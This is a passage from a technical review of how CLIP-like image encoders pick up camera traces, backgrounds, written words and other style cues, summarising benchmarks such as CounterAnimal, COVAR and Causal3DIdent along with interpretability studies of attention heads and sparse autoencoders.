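For at least some models, accuracy depended strongly on whether the images with matching processing were from the correct class (pos-same) or the wrong ones (neg-same). If processing did not affect similarity, accuracy would be the same in all four setups. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no difference. CLIP-like models were the most sensitive, followed by supervised ConvNeXt models, and self-supervised models were the least sensitive.

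Accuracy was usually only slightly below the baseline, both in all-diff and when the team assigned the training images' processing at random. Ordinary robustness tests resemble all-diff because they change only the test images, so they would miss most of this effect. However, pos-same and neg-same are extreme cases that require a different training set for every test image.

Real cameras had a similar effect. For a dataset called PairCams, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder was given one photograph as a query and had to find the other photograph of the same subject. All 47 encoders did worse when the non-matching photographs came from the same type of camera as the query. The success rates of CLIP-like models fell the most, with one model dropping from nearly 100% to below 85%.

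These experiments compare images with images, but zero-shot classification compares images with text. Suppose a smartphone adds a component of length 0.1 to an image vector of length 1, at right angles to every class prompt. The cosine similarity between two smartphone pictures then rises by 0.01, which can be enough to reorder close neighbours, but each picture's most similar class prompt stays the same. The results therefore show that camera traces can cause errors in search and nearest-neighbour classification, but not that they cause zero-shot errors.

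### Does weak augmentation explain the traces?

Self-supervised models usually train on heavily altered images, while standard CLIP training alters images very little. Ramos and colleagues suggest that this is why CLIP-like models encode more about image processing and cameras than self-supervised models do. To test the idea, they trained a ViT-B/32 CLIP model on about 15 million captioned images, with and without the colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur used for DINOv2. They did this both from random weights and from a trained OpenCLIP model.

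With augmentation, the features encoded much less information about processing, and processing affected nearest-neighbour classification much less. Probes for camera properties also tended to lose accuracy, but the drops were smaller and inconsistent.

The data, architecture and loss were the same in each comparison, so this is good evidence that augmentation weakens processing traces. It is weaker evidence that a lack of augmentation explains the gap between the families, because they also differ in their data and objectives. Ramos and colleagues point out that SigLIP models are a counterexample, because they encode less about compression despite being trained without heavy augmentation. Blur also erases some of the fine pixel patterns that compression leaves, so it would probably weaken the traces whatever their cause.

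In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared augmentation with a repair made after training. They froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels and added a linear layer on top. They trained a classifier to predict compression settings from the layer's output, while training the layer to make that prediction fail. The table gives the results in percent and the accuracy difference between pos-same and neg-same in percentage points.

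| ResNet-50 | Compression probe | Pos-same/neg-same difference | Object accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 37.3 | 2.7 | 78.2 |
| Extra augmentation | 30.7 | 1.4 | 77.3 |
| Added linear layer | 31.2 | 0.8 | 77.2 |
| Both | 24.7 | 0.3 | 76.5 |

A probe could recover about as much information about compression with extra augmentation as with the linear layer, but this information affected classification less with the linear layer. With both, the probe still scored above the 17% expected from guessing, although compression hardly affected the predictions any more. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much such information harms classification.

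The same kind of layer also improved the accuracy of many CLIP-like models on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C (a test set of artificially corrupted images), but sometimes lowered DINOv2's. This is some evidence that weakening the traces also helps with visible style changes. However, the layer's training also pushes apart the features of different images that share a compression setting, which might improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the traces.

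### Why training does not remove the traces

In the simulations described earlier, spare output dimensions took up partly shared style rather than factors private to the image, so spare dimensions may not explain why CLIP's features contain camera traces.

In *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, Gui, Ma and Ma (2025) give another reason to doubt this explanation. They prove that ideal encoders use only as many dimensions as the information shared by the two halves of a pair has. In one simulation, the halves shared two dimensions, and encoders with three output dimensions learned to use only two. The proof assumes unlimited data, encoders that can match the two halves perfectly, and a temperature that can fall to zero. CLIP's temperature cannot fall below 0.01, and no encoder could match real images and captions perfectly, so surplus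 dimensions may still be part of the explanation.

Incomplete training is more plausible, because removing a small trace barely lowers the loss. An image vector with a component of 0.1 in a direction that no caption uses, as considered above, has its cosines to all captions multiplied by √(1 − 0.1²), a reduction of about 0.5%. In the earlier example with cosines of 0.30 and 0.25, this raises the loss only from 0.0067 to 0.0069. A linear probe can still detect such a small component if little else varies in that direction. *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* makes the related argument that InfoNCE rewards information shared by image and caption but does not constrain information found only in the image.

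The traces are present early in the network. In ResNet-50, Stojnić and colleagues could already predict accurately how an image had been processed from the output of the second of five blocks of layers. With standard training, accuracy fell in the deeper blocks but stayed above chance. So deeper features can contain traces of compression simply because the network hasn't removed all of the signal, even if it never learned to detect compression.

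Some traces also help with the training task, because certain cameras and settings are more common for certain subjects. Stojnić and colleagues examined about 40 million images with Exif data from Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Images with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. Aperture differed between weddings and eyewear, and exposure time differed between birds and kitchens.

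A caption can therefore be related to the camera without mentioning it. Suppose three-quarters of football pictures and one-quarter of farmland pictures are taken with long lenses (invented figures), and an encoder cannot yet tell the two subjects apart. If its features record whether the lens was long, it can match one picture of each subject to their captions with more than 50% confidence, so the loss falls below 0.69. Daunhawer and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that factors private to the image are independent of the caption.

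To test this explanation, Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They recompressed every image, using its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. When compression was unrelated to class, a probe on the trained network predicted the compression setting at close to chance. The probe's accuracy and the influence of compression on classification both increased as the correlation grew. Probes for resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture also improved, which suggests the network had learned to encode low-level traces in general.

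They also trained models with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million web images, in which camera settings and topics had a weak, natural or strong correlation. A stronger correlation made the camera type interfere more with retrieval, while a weaker one tended to reduce the interference. But the probes showed no clear trend in how much camera information the features encoded. The correlation therefore better explains why a model uses camera information than why its features contain it. The features most likely contain it because training never fully removes a signal from the early layers, although nobody has tested this separately in a CLIP-like model.

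### Artistic style

Captions mention artistic style more often than cameras, but style is difficult to measure separately from subject and artist. A probe trained on Monet's paintings might recognise another Monet as Impressionist because of the artist's own habits. *Style or Signature?* (2026) therefore tested frozen encoders on artists who were not in the training data. Surrealism was the hardest movement for every encoder to recognise. Accuracy was 51% and 64% for two CLIP models, 50% for a supervised ResNet-50 and 38% for DINOv2. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so captions cannot be the only reason Surrealism is hard to recognise. The paper attributes the difficulty to the lack of a common visual form among Surrealist paintings.

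*Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) finds that CLIP's features represent objects, scenes and composition more strongly than brushwork or palette. As a result, CLIP often confuses styles when the paintings have similar subjects. In one case, it labelled a Post-Impressionist work as Academic because the image's cosine similarity was 0.171 with the Academic prompt and 0.167 with the Post-Impressionist one. This is consistent with the probe results, because a probe can learn to amplify a weak direction, while zero-shot classification uses the prompt vectors as they are.

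### Colour, texture and location in attention heads

The studies so far treat the image vector as a whole. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, instead trace it back to parts of the encoder. They studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which combine information from different patches, and a small network called an MLP. Every layer adds its output to a running total, so the final image vector is a sum:

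$$M(I) = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{l,h}\mathbf{c}_{l,h}(I) + \sum_{l}\mathbf{m}_{l}(I)$$

Here **c**<sub>l,h</sub> is the contribution of head *h* in layer *l*, **m**<sub>l</sub> is the contribution of that layer's MLP, and **b** comes from the initial input. All are vectors in the space shared by images and text. To remove a contribution, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced it with its average over many images. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, removing the contributions of all the MLPs lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Removing those of the attention layers before the last four also made little difference, which left the 64 heads in the last four layers to examine.

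They labelled the heads with an algorithm called TextSpan, starting from 3,498 image descriptions written with ChatGPT. For one head, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Multiply the text vector of each description by the head's contribution to each of many images.
2. Select the description whose products vary most from image to image.
3. Subtract that direction from the head's contributions and from the remaining descriptions, then repeat.

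Sixty descriptions per head preserved 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet, even when the outputs of all other parts of the encoder were replaced with their averages. Some heads had a clear theme. The top descriptions for one head were about colour, including charcoal grey, sepia and high-contrast black and white. For another, they were about textures such as pointillism, basket weave and houndstooth. For others, they were about types of place, such as parks and subway stations, or geographical locations, such as Arizona and Seoul.

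Many heads had less coherent descriptions. The top descriptions for one were grainy old film, a detailed illustration, a beach sunset and the numbers 10 and 5. The labels are also limited to the list of descriptions. The encoder therefore separates some kinds of style and content, but not all.

To test whether CLIP uses the location heads, the researchers removed them and classified the images in Waterbirds. This artificial dataset places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, and the task is to name the type of bird. The zero-shot accuracies for ViT-L/14 were:

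| Bird | Background | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbird | Water | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Waterbird | Land | 66.2 | 77.8 |
| Landbird | Water | 47.7 | 72.9 |
| Landbird | Land | 94.8 | 94.9 |

Unlike a probe, this experiment changes the features and measures the effect on predictions, so it shows that the model used information from these heads. As a control, Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads in each of five trials. The best trial raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.7% to 57.7%, so some of the gain may not depend on which heads are removed. Removing the chosen heads helped less in other models, raising accuracy from 45.6% to 57.5% in ViT-B/16 and from 37.2% to 43.3% in ViT-H/14. In ViT-H/14, it also lowered accuracy for waterbirds on water from 69.8% to 62.3%.

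ViT-L/14 still did 22 points worse on landbirds on water than on landbirds on land, so other parts of the encoder probably carry background information too. The method also requires someone to know the spurious cue and choose the heads by hand. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) likewise looks for separate sets of heads for the bird and the background.

### Directions found by sparse autoencoders

One attention head can mix several properties. A sparse autoencoder divides the representation more finely. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one recognisable property.

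Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of CLIP ViT-B/32, with 49,152 directions for each 768-dimensional vector. They amplified a sample of 12,000 directions from the last layer, and 1,322 had a strong and fairly specific effect on the model's output. Many of the others had a diffuse effect or almost none. Most of the autoencoder's directions in that layer may therefore have little influence on classification individually, although some may matter only in combination.

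On Waterbirds, Joseph and colleagues suppressed the directions that were more active for one kind of background. This raised accuracy on the worst group from 22.4% to at most 24.6%, or to 36.6% when they accepted a loss of up to four points in other groups. Suppressing single neurons chosen in the same way made no difference. The gains from suppressing directions are much smaller than those Gandelsman and colleagues achieved with ViT-L/14, but the models differ, so the methods can't be compared fairly. The same procedure worked somewhat better for blond hair, a more localised cue, in classifying celebrities' gender, where it raised accuracy on the worst group from 77.8% to 81.1%.

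In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to measure how much features depend on an image's medium. They trained their own CLIP models on different mixtures of photographs and DomainNet images. For each class, they compared the most important directions in one medium with those in another. These directions overlapped more in models trained on many media than in models trained almost entirely on photographs, by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. The models with more overlap also classified images in these media better.

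The exception was quick drawings, the crude doodles in DomainNet. At first, half the training captions named the medium, and the features of quick drawings formed a separate group. When Kempf and colleagues replaced these captions with ones that named only the object, the features moved closer to those of other media, as the theory about captions predicts. But accuracy on quick drawings of classes that the model had seen only in other media did not improve (1.7% before, 0.7% after). In its intermediate layers, the model still processed quick drawings differently and shared fewer neurons between them and other images. Making the final features look less dependent on style was not enough for the model to apply what it had learned from photographs to quick drawings.

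## When predictions follow backgrounds and written words

An OpenCLIP model correctly named polar bears in 98% of photographs with snow in the background, but in only 71% of those with grass. The comparison comes from CounterAnimal, a test set that *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced to measure how much CLIP-like models rely on backgrounds.

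### Building CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues built the set in four steps:

1. They took animal names from ImageNet's list of classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife sightings.
2. They removed photographs that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, and those in which the animal was largely hidden or too small.
3. They labelled each background by hand, choosing from 14 types such as snow, grass, water and sky.
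4. They classified the photographs with one CLIP-like model and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the most accurate background became the easy group, and those with the least accurate became the hard group.

The last step used an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M, that classified each photograph into one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The finished set has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. Some later papers call the two groups "common" and "counter".

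This procedure guarantees a large drop for the model used to select the photographs, so the results for other models are more informative. In the table, ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-bigG are vision transformers of increasing size, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. Accuracies are in percent and drops in percentage points.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
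| CLIP ViT-B/32 (selected the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's own | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's own | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
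| Supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Larger CLIP-like models had smaller drops, but more training data made little difference. Training ViT-B/16 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M gave it about five times as much data but reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Models trained on strictly filtered collections, such as DataComp-1B, did better than other models of the same size. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured effective robustness, so higher overall accuracy doesn't fully explain it.

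Part of the selecting model's drop depended on the prompt. When the team averaged the text vectors of 80 templates instead of using "A photo of" alone, the model's drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points, about the same as the drop for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with the single template.

### Are ImageNet models more robust?

The supervised models had smaller drops than most CLIP-like models of similar size. This surprised Wang and colleagues, because CLIP-like models usually do better than ImageNet models on shifted versions of ImageNet. However, the result depends on which model selects the photographs. When the team repeated the procedure with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the comparison reversed:

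| Model | Drop when CLIP selects | Drop when ResNet-50 selects |
|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two families learn different spurious cues, and that a fair test of CLIP must target the cues CLIP has learned. The table supports this for the supervised models, whose drops grew by about eight points. But the drops of the two larger CLIP models hardly changed, even though a different model had chosen the backgrounds. Some of the hard photographs may be difficult for every model, which would explain this.

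The team checked whether each animal's easy background was also the more common one in training data by searching LAION-5B, a larger collection of web images, and counting the backgrounds among the 100 best matches for each animal. There were 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass, and 30 ostriches on bare ground and none in water. For some animals, though, the harder background was at least as common, so unfamiliarity can't easily explain their drops. There were 26 arctic foxes on grass and 23 on snow, and 17 bramblings against the sky and nine on grass.

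### Learning a background cue from captions

Wang and colleagues also argue that contrastive training offers no special protection against spurious cues. They prove this for a simplified model with linear encoders and two features, one for the object and one for the background. If the background is prominent and strongly correlated with the label, the trained model makes many errors when the correlation reverses. The proof assumes that the background feature influences captions as well as images.

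They tested the idea on ColoredCOCO, an artificial dataset of nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of the images in each class had the background colour assigned to that class. In the shifted test, the objects appeared on colours assigned to other classes. The table shows accuracy in percent for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Training on ColoredCOCO | Usual colours | Shifted colours |
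|---|---:|---:|
| None (zero-shot) | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Supervised | 94.4 | 5.3 |
| Contrastive, captions name the object | 95.7 | 0.8 |
| Contrastive, captions name the object and the colour | 94.1 | 0.2 |

Before this training, the colours hardly affected CLIP's predictions. Afterwards, its predictions followed the colour almost every time, whether or not the captions named it. A ViT-B/16 did somewhat better with captions that named only the object, but it still scored just 21.0% on shifted colours. So further training on a narrow set of images can create a dependence the original model lacked, which is a risk for any method that adapts CLIP.

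### How much of the drop comes from backgrounds?

A photograph with an unusual background may be unusual in other ways too. Flamingos against the sky are usually flying, for instance, while flamingos in water are usually standing. The difference between CounterAnimal's two groups therefore reflects pose, size and lighting as well as background.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, separated these effects by removing the background. They used a segmentation model, which divides an image into objects, to isolate one object, painted everything else grey, then cropped the image around the object and enlarged it. If backgrounds caused the whole difference in accuracy, removing them should have eliminated it.

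Removing the background reduced the difference from 15.0 to 8.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The difference barely changed for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, another filtered collection, staying at about 10 and 6 points respectively. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be harder mainly for reasons other than their backgrounds.

They took the animal to be the object for which CLIP gave the correct class the highest probability. This requires knowing the answer, so the procedure is a diagnostic and not a usable classifier. Choosing the object by the certainty of five CLIP models instead hardly changed the result, giving a difference of 8.8 points. A more serious problem is that cropping also makes the animals similar in size, so some of the 6.5-point improvement may come from size and not from the background.

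With AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the object's outline as an extra input, the difference fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence against the role of backgrounds, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background pixels.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) instead examined which part of an image led to each error. They grouped patches with similar features into regions, blocked the encoder's attention to one region at a time, and measured how much the cosine similarity to the predicted class fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions with the largest drops overlapped mainly with the background.

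A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of its errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones were background-driven. Such errors therefore occurred on about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, and account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. About 60% of the errors on CounterAnimal were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The language model GPT-4o judged which pairs of classes were similar.

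This method probably underestimates the influence of backgrounds. Suppose the animal alone gives a cosine similarity of 0.26 to "jaguar" and 0.25 to "cheetah", and grass adds 0.02 to "cheetah". The model predicts "cheetah" because of the grass. But most of the similarity to "cheetah" still comes from the animal, so the method would classify this as a confusion between similar animals. A more direct test is to remove the background and check whether the prediction changes, as Rubinstein and colleagues did.

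Composite images avoid the pose problem because the same bird can appear on both backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports results for OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, the artificial dataset described earlier. CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds correctly on land but 90.5% on water. When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds, ViT-L/14's accuracy on the worst group rose from 83.6% to 96.0%. Backgrounds can therefore change CLIP's predictions, although CounterAnimal overstates how often they do so in natural photographs.

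### Varying one factor at a time

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark called COVAR to separate the background from other factors. They chose 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then made 11 more versions of each of the resulting 33,000 images: four changes of scale, two new viewpoints, two flips, a shift, a crop and a rotation. The full set has 396,000 images.

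Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original ImageNet images. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for three. Part of it may be an artefact, because image editing can also distort the object.

The next table shows accuracy, in percent, when a second factor also changed. Every column includes the new backgrounds.

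| CLIP model (training data) | Background only | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Viewpoint | Scale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 47.9 | 48.0 | 26.8 | 21.8 | 22.1 |
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 52.2 | 52.3 | 35.2 | 26.1 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 56.5 | 56.7 | 46.9 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-L/14 (DataComp-1B) | 62.2 | 61.3 | 48.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| ViT-H/14, 378 pixels (DFN-5B) | 65.2 | 65.4 | 55.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |

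Changes of viewpoint and scale hurt performance most, even for the best model, but they led to different kinds of error. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, background-driven errors made up 15.6% of all errors when only the background was new, 16.8% with a new viewpoint and 33.9% with a new scale. A small object leaves more of the image to the background, which plausibly gives the background more influence. An unfamiliar viewpoint instead makes the object itself harder to recognise.

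Larger models made fewer errors, but the share that were background-driven did not fall consistently with size. Agarwal and colleagues recommend smaller patches as one remedy. Among ViT-B models trained on DataComp-1B, the share with new backgrounds was 23.6% for 32-pixel patches and 14.2% for 16-pixel patches. But for OpenAI's ViT-B models, it was 14.0% with 32-pixel patches and 15.6% with 16-pixel patches, so smaller patches do not always help.

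### Texture and shape

COVAR also offers indirect evidence on whether CLIP-like models recognise objects by their surface texture or by their shape. A vertical flip keeps nearly all of the texture but turns the shape upside down, so it should have little effect on a model that relies on texture alone. It lowered the score of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 by 21 points and that of its ViT-L/14 by about 10, while a horizontal flip lowered neither. The orientation of an object and its parts therefore matters to these models, and more so to the smaller one. The test doesn't isolate shape, however, because a vertical flip also changes the direction of fur or feathers and turns the background upside down.

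Sketches test the opposite case, since they keep an object's outline but remove most of its texture. Plain CLIP averages about 96% accuracy across the four media in PACS, which are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Even with perfect accuracy on the other three, it would need about 84% on sketches to reach that average. Shape must therefore often be enough for CLIP to distinguish the seven classes, though these are very different from one another, such as guitars and giraffes.

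Neither result shows whether shape or texture prevails when the two conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. CLIP's image encoder has attention heads that respond to textures, as described earlier, so texture probably still contributes to predictions when it is available.

### Tracing errors to components

CounterAnimal and COVAR test factors chosen in advance. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) instead searched for unexpected causes of error. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of several CLIP-like models. Each autoencoder has 30,000 components, at most 64 of which are active for any image. They then measured how much each active component contributed to the match between an image and a prompt.

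Write *y* for the cosine between the image vector **x** and the text vector **t**, and *a*<sub>j</sub> for the activation of component *j*. The component's contribution is the amount by which the cosine would fall if its activation were zero:

$$R_j = y(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{t}) - y(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{t})\big|_{a_j=0} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The approximation on the right takes much less computation, because one backward pass through the final steps of the encoder gives the derivatives for all components.

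A simpler method is to compare each component's direction **v**<sub>j</sub> with the text vector. This can be misleading, because cosine similarity depends on the direction of the whole image vector. Apart from a small bias term, a component's contribution is proportional to

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{t}) - y\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{x})$$

Suppose the image has a cosine of 0.30 to the prompt, and a component has a cosine of 0.10 to the prompt and 0.50 to the image (invented figures). The expression is then 0.10 − (0.30 × 0.50) = −0.05. The component lowers the match, even though it points slightly towards the prompt, because it pulls the image vector further in other directions. When Dreyer and colleagues switched off components in order of estimated contribution, the cosine fell faster than when they ranked them by activation alone or by similarity to the prompt alone.

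To find errors, they first recorded how much each component usually contributes for images of a given ImageNet class. They then looked at images of other classes that nevertheless matched the class's prompt well. If a component contributed over three standard deviations more than usual, they flagged it and inspected the images by hand. With a ViT-B/16, they found 232 failure cases of four types:

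| Type | Cases | Explanation or example |
|---|---:|---|
| Compound nouns | 78 | "Egyptian cat", where one word may match without the other |
| Words with several meanings | 76 | "crane", which can be a bird or a machine |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | a property that often accompanies the class |
| Written words | 21 | text visible in the image |

Two-thirds of the cases involve the class name rather than an irrelevant visual property. However, the counts are of distinct problems and do not measure how many images each one affects.

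### Text prompts and linear classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues used these cases, along with 50 known spurious cues from ImageNet, to compare text prompts with linear classifiers trained on the same image features. They measured how well each method separated true members of a class from the misleading images. Text prompts did better than the classifiers on spurious visual cues but much worse on ambiguous names and written words. Larger models did better overall.

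The result is probably due to the two methods getting their class vectors from different sources. A linear classifier learns the class "crane" from labelled pictures of birds, so the word's other meaning has no effect, but it also learns whatever else those pictures have in common. A text vector includes the ambiguity of the name but does not depend on how a particular set of images was collected. The comparison puts text prompts at some disadvantage, because Dreyer and colleagues chose most of the misleading images for matching a text prompt too well.

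*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports a similar result for visual cues, comparing the accuracy of 89 models on images with strong and weak spurious cues. Training a linear classifier on ImageNet with a frozen CLIP encoder greatly reduced effective robustness. This result is relevant to few-shot methods, which also fit classifiers to labelled images.

In a medical example, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma from the features of WhyLesion-CLIP, a model for skin images. One of the most influential components responded to a red tint in the background, which made the classifier less likely to predict melanoma. When the team added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

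They then retrained the classifier on features with random amounts of the "red" direction added. After retraining, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points, compared with 20.6 before. This method augments features instead of images, and it worked on a cue that the researchers had already identified.

### When a written word overrides the object

In 2021, Goh and colleagues found that CLIP often classified an object with a handwritten label as whatever was written on the label. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The early test sets of real photographs were small. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), one contains 171 images of everyday objects with words on sticky notes, and another contains 110.

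A newer benchmark, SCAM, is the largest collection of real-world typographic attacks. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 99 vision-language models on SCAM fell by an average of 26% when a misleading word was present, so the problem extends well beyond the original CLIP. Words added by computer had nearly the same effect as handwritten ones, so researchers can easily produce test images, and potentially training images, in large numbers.

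Captions often repeat the words on a poster, book cover or product, so the training objective rewards the model for reading text in images, just as it rewards the model for encoding an image's medium when captions mention it.

Dreyer and colleagues found that templates such as "an image of" made text prompts more robust to written words in images, but helped less with ambiguous names. This may be because a bare class name is closer than a full phrase to a picture of the written word, although they did not test this explanation.

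### Which failures could style-invariant features fix?

Features that ignored style would prevent some of the errors above but leave others untouched.

| Cause of the error | Would ignoring style help? |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar background | Yes, but backgrounds explain only part of CounterAnimal's drop |
| Written word | Yes, if the features also ignore writing |
| Unusual size or orientation | Yes, if training includes such changes |
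| Unusual viewpoint | Only if training includes other views of the object |
| Similar-looking species | No, because the model needs more detail about the animal |
| Ambiguous class name | No, because the problem is in the text vector |

Size, orientation and viewpoint all count as style, but standard image augmentation changes size and orientation better than viewpoint. It can shrink or rotate a photograph of the front of a car, but it cannot show the back of the car by rearranging those pixels.

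Removing backgrounds narrowed the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 but hardly changed it for the two models trained on filtered data. A method that makes features ignore backgrounds could therefore look useful on an older model and have little effect on a newer one.

Changing the image features would not help much with ambiguous names. A text vector for "crane" that lies between the bird and the machine will match pictures of both, however cleanly the image encoder separates content from style. A more specific prompt, such as "a crane, a type of bird", addresses the ambiguity directly.

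Making features ignore a property can also have side effects. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) erased directions for backgrounds and other properties from the frozen features of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. Even a linear method that separated a property from others especially well still lowered performance on images that lacked the property. Similarly, features that ignored all written words would be less useful for finding a book by its cover.

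## Changing style by augmenting images

Training an encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of a picture encourages it to ignore whatever the alterations change. Suppose a program makes two copies of a photograph of a dog and crops and recolours each differently. In one copy the dog is bluish and fills the frame, and in the other it is reddish and near the left edge. The contrastive loss is higher if the features record colour or position, which differ between the copies, than if they record only the dog, which is the same in both.

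If crops and colour changes alter style and leave content alone, features learned from such pairs should capture only content. The theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues guarantees that the features will not depend on style, but it assumes that augmentation acts directly on the hidden style factors. Real augmentation acts on pixels, so one operation can change several hidden factors at once but cannot change others.

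### Rendered objects with known factors

Von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered images, to find out how common augmentations affect the hidden factors. Each image shows one of seven objects (a teapot, hare, dragon, cow, armadillo, horse or head) above coloured ground and under a coloured spotlight. Ten numbers describe the rest of the scene: three for the object's position, three for its rotation, one each for the hues of the object, ground and spotlight, and one for the spotlight's position.

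The object's class influences its rotation, position and hue. The hare, for example, tends to take on the colours of its surroundings, as Arctic hares do. The class, the ground hue and both spotlight factors are independent of one another.

The team trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with InfoNCE to match two views of the same scene. It produced eight numbers per image. The views came from one of two procedures:

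- **Image augmentation** changes the pixels. Large crops keep 80% to 100% of the image's area, and small crops keep anything from 8% to 100%. Colour distortion shifts the colours or removes them. Rotation turns the whole picture by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- **Direct changes** give chosen factors new values near the old ones, then use a rendering of a scene with those values.

After training, the team tried to predict each factor from the features. The class column below shows accuracy, where guessing would give 0.14. The other columns show *R*², averaged over the three axes for object position and rotation.

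| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Spotlight hue | Ground hue | Object rotation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Direct: hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
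| Direct: positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Direct: positions and hues | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
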